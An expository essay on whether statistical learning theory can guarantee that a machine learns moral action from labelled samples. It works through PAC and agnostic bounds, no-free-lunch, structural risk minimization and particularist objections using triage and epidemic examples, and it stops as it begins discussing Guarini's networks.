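# Learning Moral Action from Samples: What Can Be Proved, and Under Which Conditions

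## Moral action as a function, and what a learning guarantee says

Machine ethics studies how to build artificial agents whose actions are morally acceptable. Some researchers write moral rules by hand. Others take a bottom-up approach, in which people describe situations and label each with the action they think is correct. A learning algorithm then searches for a function that reproduces those labels and extends to situations nobody described. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when a pattern in a finite sample holds beyond it, provides proofs about such algorithms. Whether those proofs apply to morality depends on what they assume and what they establish.

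In *Moral Preferences* (2016), the AI researcher Francesca Rossi observed that machine-learning methods are opaque and give no assurance of correctness, and she asked, "How to prove that nothing wrong will ever happen?" One of her examples was a butler robot that has to make dinner but should not cook the cat when the fridge is empty. In *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-up Learning Frameworks* (2018), Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues took up this question for statistical learning systems, which offer no natural way to explain or justify their decisions. They asked whether such systems can embed morality in a machine so that one can prove that nothing morally wrong will happen. They concluded that this is possible within certain error bounds, assuming as many training samples as the algorithm needs.

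### Contexts, actions and the function between them

Shaw and colleagues model moral action as a function f: C → A. C is the set of moral contexts, which are descriptions of situations that call for a morally relevant choice, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. The target function f gives the correct action in every context. Their example, which they admit is somewhat contrived, is an epidemic. Each context describes properties of the disease such as its mortality rate, the actions include isolating patients and administering an unsafe vaccine, and the best strategy minimises deaths.

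A smaller example is a triage assistant in an emergency department. It records four yes-or-no features of each patient, which give 2⁴ = 16 contexts: whether the patient's life is in danger, whether treatment is likely to help, whether the patient consents, and whether the patient has insurance. The assistant has three actions: treat now, wait, or call a senior doctor. Suppose the correct function does not depend on insurance. It assigns "wait" to patients who are not in danger, "treat now" to patients in danger who consent and whom treatment is likely to help, and "call a senior doctor" to all other patients in danger.

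A training case is one moral context paired with an action presented as correct. Four training cases for the assistant might look like this:

| In danger | Treatment likely to help | Consents | Insured | Action presented as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no | treat now |
| no | yes | yes | yes | wait |
| yes | no | yes | yes | call a senior doctor |
| yes | yes | no | no | call a senior doctor |

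Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, propose collecting human judgments and applying machine learning to them. They picture the data in much the same way, as rows of plus and minus signs for six features, each ending in a Y or an N.

This model captures less than most accounts of morality do. Rossi describes an ethical theory as a function from a context to a partial order over actions, in which some actions rank above others and some pairs are incomparable. A function into A keeps only the top of that order. If the right action is to treat now, then calling a senior doctor and leaving the patient in the waiting room count as equally wrong. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) draw an old philosophical distinction between right and wrong, which do not come in degrees,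 and good and bad, which do. The target function represents right and wrong.

The function also leaves out the agent's reasons. Shaw and colleagues give the example of two people who donate to Doctors Without Borders, one because people are dying and the other because most doctors have brown eyes. Only the first responds fittingly, but the function records the same action for both. This loss is probably acceptable for a guarantee about conduct, and Shaw and colleagues openly accept it. They examine an agent's behaviour and moral rules without trying to prove anything about how it acquired them.

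### Error and the hypothesis class

Patients do not arrive evenly spread over the sixteen contexts. Let D be the probability distribution that gives the chance of each context turning up. The error of a function h is the probability that h picks a wrong action in a fresh context from D:

error(h) = Pr[h(c) ≠ f(c)], with c drawn from D.

Suppose the assistant has learned a function that ignores consent and treats every endangered patient whom treatment would probably help. It differs from f in two of the sixteen contexts, those in which an endangered, treatable patient, insured or not, refuses treatment. If all contexts were equally likely, its error would be 2/16, or 12.5%. If such patients make up 3% of arrivals, its error is 3%. The moral mistake is the same in both cases and only D has changed, so an error rate describes an agent and a population of situations together.

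The learning algorithm, or learner, has access to neither D nor f. It can compute only its training error, the share of the training cases that a function gets wrong, and a training error of zero is easy to achieve. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a predictor of whether papayas are tasty that repeats the recorded answer for every fruit in the sample and answers "not tasty" for all others. It makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong half the time on new fruit. Memorising would work for a triage assistant with sixteen contexts, since it would soon have seen them all. With thirty yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion contexts, and nearly every patient would be new to it.

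The standard remedy is to fix a hypothesis class H, the set of functions the learner can choose from, before seeing any data. There are 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, functions from the sixteen contexts to the three actions, but only 25,791 of them depend on at most three of the four features, and only 423 on at most two. A designer who chooses one of these smaller sets as H gives the learner an inductive bias, a preference for some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Some such bias is unavoidable because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning algorithm outperforms another on unseen cases when averaged over all possible target functions.

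### The guarantee

Learning theorists use two tolerances to state what a learner can achieve. The first, ε, is the tolerated error. The second, δ, is the tolerated probability that the learner's error exceeds ε. δ is needed because the training cases are drawn by chance. For example, a hospital might happen to sample a week in which nobody refused treatment. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning in 1984. In the name, "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

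In words: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner returns a function whose error is at most ε. In symbols, write S for a sample of m training cases and h_S for the function that the learner returns on S. Then

Pr[error(h_S) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, where the probability is over the draw of S.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call a class H PAC learnable if one algorithm achieves this for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, every distribution D and every target function in H, once m reaches a number that depends only on H, ε and δ. Because this number doesn't depend on D, the designer can calculate how many cases are needed without knowing anything about which patients will arrive. For a finite class, the number grows only logarithmically with the size of the class. The textbook definition covers yes-or-no labels, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that the analysis extends to any finite set of labels.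 To handle several actions, Shaw and colleagues suggest learning a separate utility score for each action and having the agent take the action with the highest score.

The tolerance ε limits how often a learned function errs, and δ limits the probability that training produces a function that exceeds this tolerance. Suppose a hundred hospitals each draw their own sample and train their own assistant, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. On average, at most five will get an assistant that errs on more than 1% of patients. The other assistants will be within the tolerance, though generally not perfect. The theorem doesn't limit how often the assistants that exceed the tolerance err. A hospital also can't tell from its training error whether it has one of them, because an algorithm that always finds a function consistent with its sample has a training error of zero at all hundred hospitals.

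All this assumes that every training case is drawn independently from one fixed distribution (i.i.d. sampling), and that the learner's error is measured on that same distribution. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, counts this as one of the two assumptions that matter in the theory. The other is that the hypothesis class contains the target function, in which case the problem is called realizable. The correct triage function uses three features, so the problem is realizable if the designer chose the class of 25,791 functions. If the designer chose the 423 functions of two features, the problem is not realizable, and every function in the class gets some patients wrong, however much data the hospital collects.

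Agnostic PAC learning covers that situation with a weaker promise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error(h_S) ≤ (smallest error of any function in H) + ε.

If the function that ignores consent is the best of the 423, with an error of 3%, then with ε = 0.01 the learner's error is at most 4%. More training cases reduce the added 1% but not the 3%.

The agnostic version also drops the assumption that the recorded features determine the correct label, which matters more for ethics than for papayas. Two patients may share all four features and still call for different actions because of something nobody recorded. The theory therefore replaces f with a joint distribution over contexts and labels, and "error" now means disagreement with the label. Suppose that in some context 60% of the labels are "treat now" and 40% are "wait". The best possible predictor predicts "treat now" and is counted as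 wrong 40% of the time. The mathematics no longer includes a separate function that gives the morally correct action, so error measures only disagreement with whoever supplied the labels.

### Two readings of "arbitrary samples"

Shaw and colleagues answer yes to Rossi's question, on the condition that one can "generate an arbitrary amount of training samples". This means that if the theorem requires ten thousand training cases, someone must be able to produce ten thousand. The cases must also be drawn independently from D, which may be any distribution and may be unknown to the learner. The guarantee does not apply to cases that someone has chosen arbitrarily, however many there are.

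The triage assistant shows why. Suppose the hospital collects its training cases from consent forms, so that every patient in the sample has agreed to treatment. The correct function and the function that ignores consent give the same answer on all of these cases, so even a million of them would not distinguish the two. Suppose instead that the hospital draws patients at random, and that 3% of arrivals are endangered and treatable but refuse treatment. The chance that a sample of 100 contains no such patient is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and for a sample of 200 it is about 0.2%. This calculation depends on random drawing, so there is no basis for it when the cases are hand-picked.

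Chosen cases can still help when added to random examples. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), which restates the PAC framework, describes a variant with "membership queries", in which the learner receives random examples and may also ask for the label of any input it chooses.

Shaw and colleagues speak of sampling C uniformly. Uniform draws satisfy the theorem, but it then bounds the error of an agent that meets every describable context equally often, which would not happen in any emergency department. The theorem doesn't need uniform sampling, but it does need the training and working distributions to be the same, and an agent's own actions can change the working distribution. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learners that improve by trial and error, notes that, unlike in supervised learning, the agent's actions influence the data it observes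 and the distribution over states shifts as its policy changes. For example, a triage assistant that makes too many people wait will meet some of them again in a worse condition.

### What such a proof leaves open

Rossi asked for a proof that nothing wrong will ever happen, which amounts to ε = 0 and δ = 0. PAC learning cannot provide one because, as Aaronson points out, no finite number of samples suffices if either value must be zero. For any sample size, some distributions contain a context rare enough for the sample to miss, and there is always some chance that the sample is just one uninformative case repeated. The theorem bounds the probability of error, and even when that probability is small, errors accumulate over many decisions. A department that sees 200 patients a day with a 1% error rate can expect two wrong decisions daily.

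Shaw and colleagues respond by changing the standard. They argue that people make mistakes too, so a machine only has to do at least as well as people. That is a reasonable position, but they are answering a different question from Rossi's.

The proof also assumes that the labels are correct. In the basic model every label is defined as f(c), and Shaw and colleagues likewise start from samples "describing morally optimal behavior". Suppose the staff whose decisions the hospital recorded habitually made uninsured patients wait. If the hypothesis class contains a function that matches this habit, the theorem still applies, and the learner will reproduce the habit to within ε. Olson, writing on artificial social agents, argues that normative beliefs from a purely bottom-up approach depend entirely on the training data, so a true one is a matter of luck. Knoks and Slavkovik find the same gap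 in reinforcement learning practice, where developers usually let people train the agent or give it feedback without asking whether that training or feedback is suitable. Even Shaw and colleagues hold that one can prove an action moral only relative to a particular ethical theory, if at all.

There are three main views on these limits. The first is that moral action is provably learnable once the stated conditions hold. The second is that no proof that matters is available. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, the philosopher Stenseke (2023) concludes from the computational complexity of ethical problems that perfect moral machines are impossible. The third view would replace proof with testing and social agreement, and Shaw and colleagues lean that way in the second half of their paper. The views differ on four assumptions: that the correct function lies in a class small enough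 to learn, that the labels are correct, that the training cases represent the situations in which the agent acts, and that a small average error is good enough.

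## The case that moral action is provably learnable under stated conditions

In the argument for provable learning, a designer restricts the functions the learner can choose from, then collects enough training cases to rule out the bad ones. Shaw and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to justify the restriction and PAC learning to determine how many cases are needed. The mathematics is sound, so the important question is which conditions must hold for it to apply to morality.

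### A specified theory and a constrained application

Shaw and colleagues set two preconditions. First, someone must specify the ethical theory by which to judge the agent, because theories disagree, as Kant's ethics of duty conflicts with Mill's utilitarianism in many imaginable scenarios. Second, the agent's environment must be sufficiently constrained. In a narrow setting, the established theories may all recommend the same action, so a proof would not depend on choosing between them. The theories conflict more often as the setting becomes more general.

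The ethical theory determines the target function f. The constrained application determines the contexts and actions and keeps the set of candidate functions manageable. For example, the triage assistant might encounter an endangered, treatable patient who refuses treatment. A utilitarian who counts only lives saved might label this patient "treat now", while a Kantian who puts the patient's decision first might choose "call a senior doctor". If a hospital mixed the two sets of labels in one sample, the same context would appear with different actions, so no function would fit the data.

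### One utility function per action

The agent in Shaw and colleagues' argument receives its whole sample before it begins to act. For actions a₁, …, aₙ, it learns one utility function fᵢ per action and takes the action with the highest utility:

f̂(c) = aⱼ, where j is the index i for which f̂ᵢ(c) is largest.

The hats distinguish learned functions from true ones. In the epidemic example, a context might be a disease's contagiousness and mortality, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the agent has learned that isolating patients has utility 2 × contagiousness − 5, that administering the unsafe vaccine has utility 2 × mortality − 9, and that doing nothing has utility 0. For a disease with contagiousness 8 and mortality 3, the utilities are 11, −3 and 0, so the agent isolates patients. For a disease with contagiousness 2 and mortality 9, the utilities are −1, 9 and 0, so the agent administers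 the vaccine.

Each training case identifies the best action for a disease, such as isolation, but contains no utilities, so the learner cannot tell how much better that action is than the others. Doubling all the utilities would not change which action is best. Shaw and colleagues require each learned utility function to have a small generalisation error. This is stricter than necessary where one action is clearly best, and may not be strict enough where two actions are nearly tied. Applying the PAC bound to the combined function f̂ avoids this difficulty, because f̂ is either right or wrong in each context.

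A learner can fit every training case and still choose wrong actions in new ones. Shaw and colleagues illustrate this with a map on which each point is a context and its colour shows the correct action. They built the map from utility functions that each have a centre (radial basis functions), so the correct action in any context is the one whose centre is nearest. They trained two learners on the same sample points. One was a multi-layer perceptron, a standard type of neural network. The other was a variant of learning vector quantization, which represents actions by prototype points and gives each context the action of the nearest prototype. Both classified every training case correctly, but the perceptron's regions differed visibly from the true ones, and the prototype learner had the smaller error on new cases.

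The prototype learner outperformed the perceptron because its built-in assumption was true of the map. On a map with regions of a different shape, the perceptron might have done better. Shaw and colleagues could check both learners against the correct answers because they had drawn the map themselves, but nobody has a map of the correct answers in ethics.

### Why the learner needs a restricted class

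The no-free-lunch theorem is the general form of this point. Suppose three patients arrive one after another, and the correct action for each is either "treat now" (T) or "wait" (W), which gives 2³ = 8 possible labellings. An assistant predicts the correct action for each patient and then finds out whether it was right. Stenseke's example has the same structure, with three days of sun or rain.

Suppose two assistants both predict T for the first patient. For each later patient, one follows precedent by predicting whatever was correct for the previous patient, and the other reverses precedent by predicting the opposite.

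| Correct labelling | Mistakes when following precedent | Mistakes when reversing precedent |
|---|---|---|
| T T T | 0 | 2 |
| T T W | 1 | 1 |
| T W T | 2 | 0 |
| T W W | 1 | 1 |
| W T T | 2 | 2 |
| W T W | 3 | 1 |
| W W T | 2 | 2 |
| W W W | 1 | 3 |

Each assistant makes no mistakes under one labelling, one mistake under three, two mistakes under three, and three mistakes under one. Every other method has the same counts, because any prediction for the next patient is wrong under half of the labellings that are still possible. Averaged over all eight labellings, every method is wrong half the time, the same as tossing a coin.

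The result also holds for an assistant that learns from a fixed sample. Suppose the triage assistant has seen the correct action for twelve of its sixteen contexts. With three possible actions in each context, there are 3⁴ = 81 ways to assign correct actions to the other four. Whichever action the assistant picks in an unseen context, it is correct in 27 of the 81, or one third.

Restricting the class H makes a training case informative about contexts other than its own. If H contains only functions that ignore insurance, the correct action for an insured patient is also correct for an otherwise identical uninsured one. Without any restriction, the twelve labels rule out none of the 81 continuations.

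Shaw and colleagues state that, for any two learning algorithms, the probability of any given record of errors has the same sum over all functions in an unrestricted H. The version of the theorem they cite is about optimisation, where an algorithm searches for the best value of a function. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) distinguishes that version from the theorems about learning from labelled examples. This mistake matters little because the theorems about labelled examples support the same conclusion.

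Shaw and colleagues conclude that moral action is learnable only if the true strategy belongs to a "well-assessable function family" with a matching learning algorithm. They consider the obvious counterexample of neural networks, which often generalise well without explicit restrictions. One explanation is that such networks implicitly favour "naturally occurring" functions. Shaw and colleagues find these implicit restrictions "far too vague to make any guarantees" about moral actions, so they don't accept a network's success at other tasks as proof that it will learn morality.

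### How much the no-free-lunch theorem shows

The average in the theorem gives equal weight to every labelling, including those with no pattern. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this uniform weighting is unmotivated and amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The labels the learner has seen then carry no information about the rest. If similar patients usually deserve similar treatment, the labellings are not equally likely, and the assistant that follows precedent can be expected to do better than the one that reverses it.

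The weaker claim that remains is that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds in every learning situation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms also take as input a hypothesis class that somebody has chosen. Such an algorithm can be justified relative to the class, because it provably does about as well as the class allows. This is why guarantees in learning theory are possible despite the no-free-lunch theorem. For any suitable class, for example, choosing the function with the fewest training errors is provably better than choosing the one with the most.

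*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that no hypothesis class is itself justified absolutely, because every class is a bad choice in some learning situations. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula for how performance depends on the situation, using an inner product of two vectors that are both indexed by all possible target functions. Roughly, a learner does well to the extent that the functions it favours turn out to be true.

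Designers must therefore make some moral judgments before the system learns from any data. A designer who admits only functions that ignore insurance has decided that insurance is morally irrelevant to triage, which most people would accept. Excluding consent in the same way would be a much worse decision, but the theorem does not distinguish between the two. Stenseke concludes that the real problem for moral machine learning is to justify the moral assumptions that make induction work. He adds that a system trained this way may not produce any new moral insight, since its makers had to know much of the answer in advance.

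### How many cases are enough

If the designer has chosen a finite class H that contains the target function, a short derivation gives the number of training cases that suffices.

1. Call a function in H bad if its error is greater than ε. The aim is a sample that exposes every bad function.
2. A bad function gives the correct action in a randomly drawn context with probability less than 1 − ε.
3. The cases are independent, so it gives the correct action in all m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
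4. H contains at most |H| bad functions. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any bad function fits the whole sample is at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ.
5. Since 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this chance is at most |H|e^(−εm).
6. The designer wants the chance to be no more than δ. Setting |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

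m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many cases, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every bad function makes at least one mistake on the sample. The target function makes none, so at least one function in H fits all the cases, and the learner can return any function that does.

Now return to the epidemic. Suppose the agent has four possible actions and scores each by a weighted sum of four properties of the disease plus a constant. That makes five parameters per action and twenty altogether. If each parameter can take 100 values, H has at most 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ functions, and ln|H| is about 92.1. For ε = δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so

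m ≥ 100 × (92.10 + 4.61), which comes to 9,671 cases.

A sample of 9,671 random cases is surprisingly small for such a large class. A bad function has less than one chance in 10⁴² of fitting all of them, so even with 10⁴⁰ bad functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most 1%. A panel that labelled a hundred cases a day would finish in about 97 days.

The tolerances have very different costs. In the table below, the small class is the one with twenty parameters.

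| Class | ε | δ | Cases that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 parameters, 100 values each | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9,671 |
| 20 parameters, 100 values each | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10,592 |
| 20 parameters, 100 values each | 0.001 | 0.01 | 96,709 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2¹⁶ values each | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 1.1 trillion |

With a tolerated error of 1%, reducing the chance of a bad outcome from one in a hundred to one in a million takes only 921 more cases, but reducing the tolerated error to 0.1% multiplies the number of cases needed by ten. Shaw and colleagues note that this number also grows linearly with the number of parameters. If d parameters can each take k values, there are kᵈ possible functions, and the number of cases depends on the logarithm of that count, ln(kᵈ) = d ln k.

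Even with linear growth, a large network needs too many labelled cases for this guarantee to be practical. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in sixteen bits, has ln|H| of about 11 billion, so the formula requires about 1.1 trillion labelled moral cases. Someone who labelled one case per second without a break would need about 35,000 years. Large networks can generalise from far less data than such formulas require, but Stenseke remarks that rigorous explanations for this are lacking.

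The triage assistant shows how much a good restriction on H can reduce the number of cases needed. With thirty yes-or-no features and no restriction, the formula requires about 118 billion cases at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, more than a hundred times the number of contexts. The designer might instead assume, before seeing any data, that the correct action depends on at most three of the thirty features, without knowing which three. This assumption about morality leaves at most 26.6 million functions and reduces the number of cases needed to 2,010.

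### When no function in the class fits

The derivation relied on the target function being in H. Where that is doubtful, learning theory offers a bound for the agnostic case. A post titled "Structural risk minimization", on an online forum for AI alignment research, applies it to moral decisions. It describes an agent that receives m moral classifications, which are thought experiments with the correct decision supplied, and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in different states of belief. For a set of n policies, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the set satisfies

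true error ≤ training error + √((ln n + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

The proof resembles the earlier one, except that it replaces the question of whether a bad function survives with the question of how far a function's training error can stray from its true error. For one fixed function, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, puts the probability of a gap larger than ε at no more than 2e^(−2mε²). Adding this up over the n functions gives 2ne^(−2mε²), and setting that to at most δ yields

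m ≥ (ln n + ln(2/δ)) / 2ε².

For the class with twenty parameters and the same tolerances of 0.01, about 487,000 cases are enough to keep training and true error within 0.01 of each other for every function in the class. This is fifty times the earlier figure because the number of cases now grows with 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it. A single mistake is enough to eliminate a candidate when the right function makes none, but when even the best function errs on some cases, the learner has to distinguish an error rate of, for example, 6% from one of 7%, which takes many more cases.

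Ensuring that the learner's choice is within 0.01 of the best function in H takes about 1.95 million cases. With 487,000, the best function may look up to 0.01 worse on the sample than it is, and the chosen one up to 0.01 better, so the chosen function could be up to 0.02 worse than the best. To keep the total within 0.01, each gap must be at most 0.005, which requires the larger sample.

In return, the designer gets a guarantee that holds even if the chosen class is wrong. If the learned policy errs on 6% of 487,000 training cases, its true error is at most 7%, with 99% confidence. If it errs on 30%, the designer knows that something is wrong with the class, the features or the labels, but can't tell which from the bound.

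### Penalising larger policy sets

The margin in the agnostic bound grows with the number of policies, so the forum post concludes that an agent can reduce its risk by considering fewer options. The post compares this to the "optimizer's curse". When an agent can't measure exactly what it wants and optimises a proxy instead, the option that scores best is likely to be one that the proxy overrates, and the problem gets worse as the agent considers more options.

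Structural risk minimization, an established method in learning theory, builds the lesson into the choice of policy. The designer arranges the policies in nested sets P₁ ⊂ P₂ ⊂ P₃ and so on, of sizes n₁, n₂, n₃. A policy's score is its training error plus the margin for the smallest set that contains it:

score(p) = training error of p + √((ln nᵢ + ln(2/δ)) / 2m).

The agent picks the policy with the lowest score, so it will take a policy from a larger set only if the improvement in training error outweighs the increase in the margin. The post suggests listing all computer programs in order and letting Pᵢ contain the first i. The agent then never has to stop searching at a fixed point, but programs further down the list are harder to justify, so the amount of data limits how hard the agent optimises.

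The triage classes show how this works. Suppose the best function of two features is the one that ignores consent, and that it errs on 3% of the sample, while the correct function of three features makes no mistakes. With δ = 0.05, the scores are:

| Smallest class containing the function | Number of functions | Training error | Score with 100 cases | Score with 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
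| At most two features | 423 | 3% | 25.1% | 10.0% |
| At most three features | 25,791 | 0% | 26.3% | 8.3% |
| All four features | about 43 million | 0% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The agent chooses the correct function with 1,000 cases, but with 100 it chooses the one that ignores consent, even though that function is wrong about all three patients in the sample who refused treatment. Under this method, three refusals are too little evidence to justify a more complicated rule. That is reasonable in statistics, where exceptions are often noise, but a moral exception may be rare and still matter a great deal.

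The post's calculation also has a gap, because the theorem covers one set of policies at a time and the post uses the same δ for every set. With three sets at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one bound fails could be as high as 15%, and with an infinite list of programs the formula as written gives no overall guarantee. Standard versions of the method fix this by giving larger sets smaller shares of δ, which makes the penalty somewhat steeper.

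The post acknowledges two limits. Its bound assumes that moral problems come from the same fixed distribution in training and in use, an assumption the post concedes "does not really make sense". The agent also stops learning once it has received its examples and selected a policy, unless that policy can itself learn, and finding such a policy would apparently take far too many examples. A commenter on the post identified changes in the distribution as the main problem and suggested using statistical tests to detect them, but had not worked out the mathematics.

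### What Shaw and colleagues' argument requires

Shaw and colleagues' formula gives a number of cases that is sufficient but may not be necessary. They nevertheless call it a "lower bound" for the required number, and in their conclusion they claim to be able to prove how much learning an agent needs to behave morally with negligible error. If a class contains just two functions, one that treats every patient now and one that makes every patient wait, a single correctly labelled case settles which is right, whereas the formula gives 530 at ε = δ = 0.01. Shaw and colleagues say that far fewer samples may be needed in practice, and that better guarantees require more specific information about H. For infinite classes, the VC dimension supplies such information. The figure of 1.1 trillion therefore doesn't rule out a large network learning morality from fewer cases, though this theorem wouldn't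 guarantee the result.

The cases must also come from the distribution that the agent will meet in use. Shaw and colleagues propose uniform sampling, which can differ greatly from that distribution. With thirty yes-or-no features, 1% of all contexts is more than ten million, and no hospital will see that many different kinds of patient. An assistant could therefore have an error of 1% under uniform sampling and still be wrong about every patient the hospital sees.

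The derivation uses realizability only at the end. Steps 1 to 6 hold whether or not H contains the target function, and they show that any function in H that fits a large enough random sample is probably good. Realizability ensures that H contains a function that fits. Without it, the theorem remains true but may not apply to any function in H, because every one may get some training case wrong. The theorem also gives no method for finding a function that fits, and it doesn't cover learners that fit only most of the cases.

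This condition is hard to meet when people supply the labels. If one label in a thousand is a mistake, a sample of 9,671 will contain about ten mistakes, and even the target function will not fit the sample. The learner will then find either no function that fits or a wrong one. The agnostic bound, with its figures of 487,000 and 1.95 million cases, is therefore more realistic for human judgments. Shaw and colleagues give only the smaller, realizable bound.

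They write that meeting their conditions, by finding a suitable model and acquiring a large training set, "may prove to be harder" than writing the moral rules by hand, the problem machine learning was supposed to solve. They then turn to other ways of evaluating a learned moral function, through consensus among agents and the consistency of its rules.

The admission seems right for morality in general, where nobody can list the relevant features, let alone specify a class of functions certain to contain the correct one. But it is too pessimistic for some narrow applications. People often know which considerations matter to a decision but not how much weight each deserves. A public health agency might agree that four properties of a disease determine the right response but be unable to specify the twenty numbers involved. If it can also draw cases at random from the outbreaks it will actually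 face and label them reliably, it can use the theorem to calculate how many cases it needs, and it could feasibly collect that many.

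## The case that no useful proof is available

The public health agency can calculate how many cases it needs because its officials agree on the four properties that determine the right response to an outbreak. Some philosophers deny that morality in general depends on any such list of properties. Others suspect that a machine trained on moral judgments can only return the views its makers put in. Some papers also claim to derive from results in computer science that a perfectly moral or perfectly safe machine cannot exist.

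### Moral concepts without a descriptive shape

In the early 1980s the philosopher John McDowell argued that the acts to which a moral word applies may have nothing in common that anyone could state in purely descriptive terms. Kind acts, for example, include telling a friend a painful truth and withholding one from a dying stranger. People who see the point of calling acts kind can add to a list of such acts, but an outsider who had only the list, written without moral vocabulary, might have no idea how to continue it. Philosophers call this the shapelessness thesis, which *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2013) defines as the claim that the actions to which a moral concept correctly applies share no natural commonality, or shape. A learning algorithm is in much the same position as the outsider, since it has to continue the list from features and labels.

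Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, reaches a similar conclusion from a claim about reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), generalists understand morality in terms of moral principles, and particularists reject this. Dancy holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. In triage, for example, a patient's refusal normally counts against treatment. But if low blood sugar has confused the patient, the refusal may count for nothing, or may even be a symptom that makes treatment more urgent.

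Dancy states a more cautious position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. On this view, there may be some moral principles, but moral thought can be rational without them, and they are "at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not require". This does not rule out a machine learning to make moral judgments. The position concerns what a good judge has to know, and a learner that matched the judge's verdicts could also do without the principles.

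The sceptic has to mean that nobody who doesn't already know the target function f can specify, in descriptive terms, a learnable hypothesis class that contains it. Any class that people could write down would then either leave f out or be too large for anyone to collect enough cases. The simpler claim that no learnable class contains f is false for every function. The class whose only member is f contains f, and a learner that has this class can return f without seeing any cases.

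Dancy's point about reasons does not support so strong a conclusion. "Refusal counts against treatment if the patient is lucid and in favour if the patient is confused" is a pattern in two features. It belongs to the class of functions that depend on at most three of thirty features, as does every other way in which three features can reverse one another's significance. Such interactions do increase the number of cases needed for learning. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound for a finite class gives 2,010 cases if three features interact, about 115,000 if ten do, and about 115 million if twenty do. Interactions also limit which classes the designer can use. The epidemic agent scores its actions by weighted sums, so it cannot represent a feature that changes the verdict from "treat" to "wait" in some cases and from "wait" to "treat" in others.

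So a designer can accommodate a good deal of what Dancy says about reasons. The shapelessness thesis is the more serious threat.

### The pattern argument

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from the way descriptive information guides moral judgment. Someone learns that an act broke a promise and thinks it wrong. On learning that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, the person judges the act right, then wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result. Only the description has changed at each step.

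Their argument against shapelessness starts from how people learn words like "right" and "wrong". People learn them from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new acts, often in agreement with one another. If right acts had no descriptive pattern, the examples would give no guidance about the next act. There must therefore be a pattern that learners pick up, even if none of them can state it. Since people do learn from few cases, the no-free-lunch result implies that they cannot be treating every possible continuation as equally likely.

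Jackson, Pettit and Smith also appeal to a principle that Tsu quotes as "predication supervenes on nature". A predicate applies to things because of how they are, so two acts that are alike in every descriptive respect must get the same moral verdict. This ensures that f is a function, with one correct action for each fully described context. It doesn't establish that f has a pattern, because a table of verdicts filled in by rolling dice would also be a function. The case for a pattern therefore has to come from the argument from learning.

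That argument seems right, but it doesn't give a designer what the PAC theorem requires. It shows at most that there is a pattern in what people learn to call right. The pattern may depend on emotions, interests and an upbringing that human learners share, which is roughly what McDowell thought. A machine without these could learn from the same examples and judge new cases differently. A designer would then need a hypothesis class that reproduces human sensibility. Such a class might exist, since brains are finite, but it could still be far too large to learn from any feasible sample.

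Particularists have not conceded the argument either. Tsu finds no compelling reason to reject the shapelessness thesis and some good reason to believe it, and concludes that particularism remains "a live option". Dancy answered in 1999 by pointing to artificial neural networks, which might generalise from old cases to new ones without general rules. His answer separates learning from principles but not from patterns. A trained network computes a definite function of its inputs, and its architecture determines which functions it could have computed. If moral competence resembles such a network, a machine may be able to acquire it even though nobody can write it down. Dancy's reply therefore helps the case for learnability on balance.

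Some particularist claims have no bearing on learnability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers the refined principle that killing is wrong except in self-defence. Particularists hold that even when this principle and the particular features of a case lead to the same verdict, the features rather than the principle determine the act's moral status. This claim concerns what makes an act wrong, whereas the function f specifies only which acts are wrong, so f would be the same whether or not the claim is true.

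Even if moral verdicts were truly shapeless, a guarantee would be possible if exceptions to a simple rule were rare. Suppose a rule that uses three of thirty features gives the correct action for 97% of patients, and the correct actions for the other 3% follow no pattern. Nobody can write down a class that contains f and is small enough to learn, but with about 416,000 labelled cases, the agnostic bound still guarantees an error of at most 4%, with 95% confidence. To rule out a useful proof, the sceptic has to show that moral verdicts often depart from every manageable pattern, and neither McDowell's argument nor Dancy's includes an estimate of how often they do.

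### Guarini's network for killing and letting die

The philosopher Marcello Guarini took up Dancy's suggestion and in 2006 began training small networks on moral cases. The first simulations suggested that a network might classify such cases without explicit principles, but that getting it to revise a classification is harder. In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), Guarini describes a later version and examines what it had learned.

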